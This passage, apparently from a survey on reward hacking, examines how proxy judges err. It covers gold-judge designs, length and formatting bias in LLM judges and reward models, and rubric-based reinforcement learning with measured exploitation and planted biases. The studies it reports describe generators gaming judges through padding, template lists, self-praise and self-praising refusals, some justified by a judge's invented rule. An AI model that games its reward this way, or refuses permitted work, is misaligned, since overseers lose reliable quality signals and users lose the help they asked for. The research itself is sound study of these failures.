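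A count of errors can also mislead because errors differ in their effects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as any difference between a proxy's score and the true reward, and proves that some errors speed up learning. In the simplest version of its model, training pushes a response up or down at a rate equal to the response's probability times how far its score is above or below the average.

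Suppose a generator gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a useless one otherwise, and the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards the excellent answer is 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008, while the push towards the mediocre answer is 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10. Training on the true reward therefore favours the mediocre answer at first, and the generator may stay near it for a very long time. If a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01 and training pushes up only the excellent answer.

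The proof covers a simplified generator with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that weight errors by their expected harm. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the link was sometimes weak. For the error view, the proof means that an error in a scorer's preferences need not make the generator worse. But sorting errors into harmful and beneficial ones again requires a true reward, which Shang and colleagues assume exists.

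### Errors in the copy and errors in the original

If g is the gold judge's score, the training judge's error, r − u, has two parts:

$$r - u = (r - g) + (g - u)$$

The first part is the difference between the copy's score and the gold judge's, and the second is the gold judge's error. The scores below are invented and cover three responses to the essay request. The true utility is the score from a reader who wanted the essay written.

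| Response | Training judge r | Gold judge g | Reader u | Copy's error r − g | Gold judge's error g − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decent essay | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Text that impresses only the training judge | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| A refusal that praises itself | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The gold-judge design measures only r − g, so it identifies the second response as reward hacking but counts the third as a complete success. Someone choosing between judges by gold score would pick the distilled reasoning judge and end up with a generator that refuses to write essays.

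Better copying can't solve this, since a perfect copy would have all of the gold judge's errors. It may even make those errors easier to exploit. The non-reasoning judges had different weaknesses, and their generators learned to exploit those. The distilled judges had learned the gold judge's way of reasoning, so a trick that worked on them was more likely to work on the gold judge too. Liu and colleagues show that distillation was essential for high gold scores. A plausible explanation is that it passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, but they don't test this directly.

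Liu and colleagues could not call the refusals adversarial by the gold score, so they judged them against what the users had asked for. Few people would object, because the gold judge did not follow its instructions and relied on a rule that did not exist. Even someone who thinks an assistant should refuse forbidden requests would reject these refusals.

Other changes would be much harder to classify. Suppose the generator had learned to write essays with a confident tone and a short summary at the top, and both judges had given them a 9. The copy's error would again be 0, whether the gold judge had scored good writing correctly or had overrated the essays because they had summaries.

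As with Skalse and colleagues' hackable pairs, the scores don't show which of the two judges is wrong. If researchers treated the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge as correct instead, texts that had counted as reward hacking would count as good responses that gpt-oss-120b underrated.

### What the design was for

Gao and colleagues used their gold model to study what happens when a generator optimises an imperfect copy of a scorer. The original only had to be fixed, easy to query and hard to copy, and they never offered it as a definition of quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to make it hard to copy. A large gold model is too complex for a small proxy to capture fully, just as human preferences are too complex for a reward model.

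Their list of limitations also notes that they measured the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the more philosophical side of the second mismatch. They expected that none of their models could actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. The refusals are at least close to this kind of manipulation, although the Llama generator found them by trial and error and need not have planned to deceive.

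This is a good defence of the 2022 experiment, because a curve that shows when a copy stops being useful is informative whether or not the original's judgments are good.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the shape of the curve can depend on which judge is being copied. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared reward models trained on three kinds of label. With labels from people, and with simulated labels designed to vary as people's do, better optimisation improved the generator up to a point and then made it worse. This decline did not appear with labels from a single plain GPT-4 judge. Random variation in the labels seemed to be enough to bring the decline back, and the decline was strongest when the labels also came from 13 different simulated annotators. A researcher who had used only the plain GPT-4 judge might have concluded that the problem was rare. Gao and colleagues raise the related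 concern that results from one reward model copying another may not carry over to people, because reward models resemble each other.

The defence covers using a gold score to measure how well a copy holds up under optimisation, but not treating a rising gold score as proof that the responses are getting better. Liu and colleagues found the refusals only by reading the responses, at a stage of training when the gold score was near its highest.

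## Longer and more heavily formatted answers

Scorers tend to favour longer answers, as well as answers with headings, lists and bold type. Extra length can make an answer better. If someone asks whether a used car is worth its price, a paragraph on likely repair costs is more useful than one that restates the question and wishes the buyer luck. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways to work out how much of the preference for length and formatting reflects better answers.

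### Length in early reinforcement learning

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD contains artificially generated preferences between conversational replies. Answers grew longer on all three, with the average length on WebGPT rising from 100 to 230 tokens.

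The researchers sorted answers from before and after training into length bands 20 tokens wide to see how much of the rise in reward came from length. The reward within each band should rise if training makes answers of a given length better, but stay the same if training only moves answers into longer, higher-scoring bands. On WebGPT, only about 2% of the gain occurred within bands.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the words entirely:

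$$R = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1 \right|$$

Here L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT, so an answer of that length earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The table shows how often simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred each method's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Data | Share of reward gain within length bands | Trained on reward model | Trained on length formula | Longest of 8 answers, no training |
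|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the reward models, but the last column suggests that the annotators weren't judging by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the model trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptively to reach the target. They accept that optimising for length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative. They also warn that the simulated annotators may themselves have a length bias.

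The original comparisons favoured longer answers only mildly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet most of what the reward model learned from WebGPT was to favour length. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing the Stack data also reduced accuracy, from 70% to 61.9%, but it improved the generator. The generator's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the annotators preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time, so favouring length was unnecessary for Stack's technical questions.

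### A regression that sets length aside

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

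Their remedy was a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x,

$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta / s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the tenth hundred. γ_x represents how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ terms let that difficulty affect the two models differently. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions to get the *length-controlled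 win rate*.

This estimates what the judge would prefer if the two answers were equally long. Treating it as a measure of quality also assumes that length contributes nothing to quality once the other two terms are fixed. The regression can't test that assumption, because it uses only the lengths and the verdicts.

Suppose two assistants answer questions about used cars, and all the questions are equally difficult, so the instruction term can be ignored. On half the questions, each assistant's answer is as long as the baseline's and wins 50% of the time. On the other half, it is 200 words longer and wins 71% of the time. The first assistant uses the extra words to restate the question, and the second uses them to list likely repairs and their costs. The standard deviation of the length difference is 100 words for each assistant. A model term of 0 and a φ of 0.95 fit both assistants' win rates,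 because σ(0.95 × tanh 2) is about 0.71.

| Invented win rates | Assistant that restates the question | Assistant that lists repairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 61% | 61% |
| LLM judge, length-controlled | 50% | 50% |
| Careful readers | 50% | 61% |

The two assistants' lengths and verdicts are identical, so the correction removes 11 points from each result, even though those points came from bias for the first assistant and from real content for the second.

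The correction brought AlpacaEval's rankings of 38 real models closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Dubois and colleagues found that the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement could be chance (p = 0.07), but GPT-4 Turbo plausibly gave length more weight than the voters did. The voters also favoured longer answers, so length may still deserve some credit.

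Four months later, the Arena's organisers applied a similar correction to the human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression behind the rankings. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. An advantage of one unit on the normalised length scale would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

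The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS warns that longer answers may have better content, for example when they explain their reasoning. It also describes the choice of what to subtract as "to some extent up to our interpretation". LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the features subtracted.

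A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was about as long as the baseline's and much better. The regression attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length and predicted that they would have won at full length. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced it to 12.2%, still over three times the uncorrected rate.

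### Information and length

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked what a judge might be rewarding when it prefers a longer answer, instead of subtracting length. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, and it usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer a reader couldn't have predicted from the instruction.

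In one test, researchers pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times in a row, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the single copy more often than not. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. At least in these tests, the judge wasn't rewarding length alone.

Hu and colleagues then compared the judge with people. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers under three instructions beat its ordinary answers.

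| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In every row, length control moves the judge's result further from people's. These answers resemble those of the assistant that lists repairs, because GPT-4 wrote more when it was asked for more detail, and people liked the detail. The finding is compatible with the improved correlation that Dubois and colleagues reported, because they ranked many models, some of which may simply be wordy, while this table follows one model under three instructions. People may also overrate long answers, in which case agreeing with them doesn't prove quality.

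As an alternative, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer in the same length band, such as 200 to 400 words. With this method, the judge's win rates were within about one point of those from human judgments. But the method tests whether an answer is good for its length, so a 150-word answer is compared only with other short answers, even if the user needed a thousand words.

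The split into desirability and information mass doesn't show which long answers deserve their scores. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge accepts an answer, so it depends on the judge's standard. Information mass includes false and unwanted information. In one of their examples, someone asks whether a tweet is offensive. The judge preferred a very long analysis, which may well have contained more information, but people preferred a shorter reply.

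### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to edit an answer and see whether scorers and people react the same way. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original would also have measured any side effects of rewriting.

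Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. The table compares these judgments with the results from four reward models trained on the same preference dataset.

| Feature added | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same |
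| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Agreement with the user | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

These rates could match even if the reward models and people preferred the feature in different pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted disagreements pair by pair. The reward models disagreed with people on 12.6% of the pairs for lists and on more than half of the pairs for both jargon and vagueness. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from people most on length and vagueness.

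If human preference is the standard, favoring lists is mostly sound, at least for short, single-sentence questions like those in the test. A leaderboard that subtracts the effect of list formatting would discount something people want. But this doesn't justify using lists everywhere. Eisenstein and colleagues trained generators that put half their replies into lists, and a test on 100 questions that suit lists wouldn't show whether that was too many.

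The length test measures a preference for padding rather than for longer answers with more to say, because GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o also may not have followed that instruction exactly. In the paper's illustration, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise is lengthened partly by recommending at least 30 minutes a day and mentioning the hormone cortisol. A reader might like the advice or dislike the technical language, and neither reaction would be about length alone.

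The training data help explain the reward models' preferences. When only one of two answers used lists, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, but people in the controlled test chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Jargon may have been common in answers that raters liked for other reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

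They then retrained the reward models on extra examples in which an answer without the feature beat one that had it. This reduced how often the models preferred longer answers by 15.2 percentage points, bringing them closer to people's rate. But when the models' preferences about length were compared with people's pair by pair, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The models learned to choose long answers less often, but it isn't clear that they learned which long answers people liked. For lists, where the models had matched people well, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though this change was also within the margin of error.

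### Corrections during training

Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a generator on their corrected reward models, so they couldn't tell whether it would learn to bypass the correction. More recent work has tested this, with mixed results.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO increased its average answer length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the rewards within each group of answers to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. If LLM judges tend to favour long answers, this gain without extra length is good evidence that most of the doubling was unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the answers improved, because the judge could have other biases.

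In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), researchers trained a generator using rewards from a fixed critic model whose scores favoured shorter answers. They estimated how the scores varied with length and subtracted that trend at four strengths, from no correction to full correction. Over training, the length of the answers changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34% respectively. The paper describes both the shortening under no correction and the lengthening under full correction as exploitation, since neither made the answers more correct.

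A developer could presumably find a strength between the second and third settings at which length stays constant, but constant length wouldn't show that the reward now tracks correctness. The paper's main method instead turns the corrected score into a pass or fail, so the generator gets no extra reward for raising the score once an answer passes.

Overcorrection can also occur in the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on questions with known answers. Some had been trained to remove a preference for verbosity, and these could prefer a short wrong answer to a longer correct one, which is an error under both views. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure, so a generator that can no longer increase its reward through length may do so through another feature.

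Without an external standard, nobody can tell how strongly length should correlate with the score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared, and training generators with the resulting reward model did not harm their reasoning or knowledge. That correlation could still be too high or too low. A correlation of zero would be right only if good answers were not longer on average than bad ones.

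### Useful features that people don't want

The same problem arose earlier in research on images. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these errors may arise because the network relies on real patterns in its data. These *non-robust features* predict the correct label well, but they are brittle and people can't make sense of them.

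In one experiment, researchers altered images so that a network classified them differently, for example a dog as a cat. They labelled each altered image with its new class and trained a second network on many such images. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the second network still learned to classify ordinary images, so the patterns it had picked up must have carried real information about cats and dogs.

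Length is also predictive and easy to change. In the comparisons that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer won between 56% and 63% of the time, so a reward model that gives some credit for length has learned its data correctly. But a generator can add words without adding anything useful, just as an attacker can alter the pattern in an image without changing the animal it shows.

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, considers the philosophical consequences if networks detect features that help them predict but that people can't understand. We can't tell from successful prediction alone whether such a feature is worth relying on or is an artefact of how the network processes images. The title of a longer version, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recalls Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of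 induction", in which two rules fit everything observed so far but disagree about later cases, as with "plus" and "quus".

The comparisons used to train a reward model can likewise fit two rules, that thorough answers are better and that long answers are better. If most of the long answers in the data are thorough, the two rules almost always give the same ranking. The rankings diverge once a generator learns to write long answers that aren't thorough.

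Researchers dispute how widely the account of Ilyas and colleagues applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since a network should then be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. It calls these *adversarial bugs*, or blind spots in one particular set of network weights.

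That distinction could explain why Eisenstein and colleagues' groups of reward models caught some errors but not the excess of lists. Combining reward models may reveal an error that only one of them makes, but not a real pattern that all of them learned from the same data.

Length, like plausible working in Zhou's experiment, can be real evidence of quality until generators learn to produce it for its own sake. Supporters of the judged-quality view can argue that the scorer's preference for length is sound for the answers it learned from. Supporters of the error view can reply that the preference may not stay sound once developers use the scorer to train generators. Both can be right, so a developer who finds the preference sound before training a generator has to check it again afterwards.

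Answers differ from images in that people may disagree about the right verdict. People can agree that the altered dog is still a dog, but one used-car buyer may want the extra detail in a longer answer and another may not, even if every sentence is true. The link between feature and quality is also less stable than in the workshop example. The start-time encoding takes two seconds however many generators learn to use it, whereas a preference for long answers becomes less useful as generators learn to pad.

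## Rubrics as a partial specification

Someone who asks whether a used car is worth its price might want to know about likely repairs and whether to have the car inspected, and certainly doesn't want false claims. A developer can write these preferences as a rubric and have an LLM judge check them one at a time instead of giving an overall impression. The rubric is then part of a specification. A reader can check the verdict that a response names two repairs against the response itself, but would find it hard to show that a score of 7.4 is wrong.

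### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion holds for the response and to 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

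A response receives a criterion's weight if it has a desirable property or lacks an undesirable one. The table applies the formula to an invented rubric for the used-car question.

| Response | Two repairs with costs (5) | Advises an inspection (3) | False claim about the car (−2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two repairs with costs, advice to inspect | yes | yes | no | (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1.0 |
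| One repair with its cost, advice to inspect | no | yes | no | (0 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 |
| The first response plus a false claim | yes | yes | yes | (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8 |
| The first response plus six paragraphs on the manufacturer's history | yes | yes | no | (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1.0 |

If a careless judge credits the second response with two repairs, its reward doubles to 1.0, and anyone can find the mistake by counting the repairs. The fourth response earns 1.0 even from a careful judge, because the rubric has no criterion for length or relevance.

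Real rubrics are longer and odder. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces one from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. It lists 16 criteria for an answer about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some require the answer to give the range of 1 to 4 years and avoid unnecessary words. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses of each of two technical names. A short program could reliably check for the phrase and the names, but few parents would care about either. Avoiding unnecessary words would matter more to them, but such a program can't judge which words are unnecessary.

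### Criteria that the judge credits wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways training on a rubric can go wrong. In *verifier failure*, the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. A *rubric-design limitation* is a gap in the rubric itself, so a response can meet more criteria and still be worse.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, in others. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses. The design resembles the experiments with a gold judge, except that the verdicts of the panel and the training judge differ on individual criteria, so a person can inspect each difference.

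The *exploitation rate* measures how much of what the generator has just learned to get credit for is undeserved by the panel's standard:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

N is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the training judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 100, and the panel unanimously rejects those that make up 39 of that weight, the rate is 39%.

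| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The exploitation rate is a share, so it could rise simply because the generator had run out of real improvements. That seems to explain part of the rise. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then fell to 0.36, while the weak judge's own reward kept rising. But the number of undeserved credits also grew. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters did better by the panel's standard, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points.

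Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when it was at most implied. In the other 29.4%, the response mentioned something related but not what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both.

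Mistakes of the first kind are mostly as clear as miscounting the repairs. Whether something is a mistake of the second kind depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. If a criterion requires the answer to state that a symptom needs urgent care, and the answer says to go to hospital tonight, a generous reader would give credit and a literal one might not. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions behind this count, following a prompt that was written on the assumption that the training judge had been fooled, so we can't tell from the count how many of the credits were defensible.

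### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference but say it isn't the ground truth. To test it, they compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on 200 prompts, about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria that experts passed and those they failed. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

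| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, the strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, counting only unanimous rejections as failures | 80.5 | 80.3 |

In published comparisons, the panel members and the strong training judge all agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, and the training judge did slightly better than GPT-5.4 in both fields. The experts' verdicts therefore give little reason to side with the panel when it rejects 15% to 21% of that judge's new credits. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because a rejection must be unanimous, but the rates are lower bounds only if the unanimous rejections are right.

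The case against the weak judge is much stronger. Yang and colleagues found the same divergence with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. They point out that a fixed bias in the reference judge would raise or lower all its scores, but couldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. They admit that the reference judge's errors could produce this pattern if they changed as the responses changed, so they also looked at the responses. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which few people would defend as good answers. On the science questions, every late response ran to the maximum length.

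Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a check that needs no panel. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable the same answers became without the rubric. This *self-internalization gap* shrinks as the generator learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and under the weak judge the two stopped improving at roughly the same point. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but because it treats the rubric as the goal, it misses whatever the rubric leaves out.

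Yang and colleagues reduce exploitation by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step, the same ones for all responses to a prompt. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then earns its reward only some of the time, and nobody has to decide which credits are errors. With about half of the criteria dropped, an 8-billion-parameter generator's average reference score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical questions, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on scientific ones. The scores still fell from their peak, but by less.

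### Answers that meet the rubric and get worse

With the strong judge, the reward and the panel's verdicts rose together, so the generator was meeting more of the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the medical generator's answers from before and after training. The panel's three models preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

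| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had an LLM classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and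 they haven't yet tried training with rebalanced rubrics.

They call the result reward hacking, but whether that is right depends on which judges one trusts. The "rubric-free" judges lacked only the rubrics for individual questions. Their instructions still described five dimensions of quality, two of which, conciseness and relevance, penalize padding. Under those instructions, a long list with several errors should also score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but like the rubrics it is a written one, and it favours the untrained generator's style.

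Even scoring factual correctness requires a choice between counting false claims and measuring their share of all claims. The scale uses the count, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more, so an answer almost three times as long will usually score lower even if its claims are no less reliable. Answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims was almost unrelated to the criteria met. A patient who may act on any of the claims has good reason to care about the count, while a student gathering facts for an exam might care more about the share.

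The trained generator does better by a third standard, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.21 to 0.32 with the strong judge. With the weak judge, it peaked at 0.29 and fell to 0.28, which Mahmoud and colleagues take as evidence of a real loss of quality. If that fall counts as evidence, so should the gain with the strong judge. But 76.1% of HealthBench's weight also rewards presence, so it may overlook the same faults. The rubric-free judges rated the trained generator's HealthBench answers slightly lower overall than the untrained generator's (4.41 against 4.64).

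### A bug and a missing rule

A verifier failure is like a bug in a solver, such as one that makes it return overlapping schedules. A gap in the rubric is like an incomplete specification. If the manager forgot to write down that job 7 needs a licensed operator, even a solver with no bugs may schedule the job for a day when the operator is away. The manager then has to add a rule rather than replace the solver.

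The first comparison holds only for some criteria. Anyone can check a schedule for overlaps without asking another solver, but checking whether a layperson can understand an answer's language takes another judge. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of models as their reference, and they acknowledge that it might share blind spots with the judges it checks. The rubric leaves the judges less to agree on, and applying a criterion such as "names at least three symptoms" is almost just counting.

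The second comparison fails on the question of who decides that a rule is missing. Once the schedule had failed, everyone in the workshop would agree that it lacked a rule about the licensed operator. Most people would also agree that the used-car rubric should penalize false claims more heavily, but they might not agree on how much to penalize length. Mahmoud and colleagues add that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but nobody can list all the ways an answer might mislead, ramble or sound too certain.

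### Biases planted on purpose

Panels are needed because nobody knows a real judge's errors in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by planting the errors themselves. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge checks only for a chosen feature b, such as a sentence in which the response praises itself. The generator trains on the sum:

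$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

The researchers recorded both parts separately, so they could see when the generator started to earn the bonus instead of improving. They trained Qwen3-4B with four planted preferences on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (an instruction-following dataset). Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it, so 1 means the feature is not associated with success.

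| Planted preference | Dataset | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring endings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| "Feel free" endings | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| "Empower" and related words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part structure | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Generators usually took longer to learn features that were less common in successful answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training reinforces both. The pattern comes from only six runs, but if it holds, generators will first learn the preferences that are hardest to distinguish from quality.

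The damage also varied. Without a planted preference, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The final score was 44.4 with a bonus for "feel free" endings, 43.2 with one for polite endings and 36.1 with one for self-praise. Under the less strict of the two definitions of reward hacking, which requires the generator to end up worse than it started, only self-praise qualifies on this measure.

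The errors in CHERRL are known because the researchers declared them to be errors. Formally, the bonus is just another rubric criterion with a positive weight. Wang and colleagues planted the bonus for the word "empower" as a bias, so it counts as one, while the required phrase "ligament laxity" is a criterion because it is in the rubric. A clinic that wanted its assistant to end every reply with a reassuring sentence could use the same formula and call the result a success. The judge J_unbiased is called unbiased only because nobody added a bonus to it. It is an ordinary LLM with its own unknown preferences, and Wang and colleagues call its score an operational reference.

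Planted biases are most useful for testing detectors. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and combined scores, but not the components of those scores. The agent's best version dated the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the change was gradual. It was less reliable at identifying what had changed. For the run with polite endings, it reported that responses were padded with comments about the answer itself.

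### Penalties written during training

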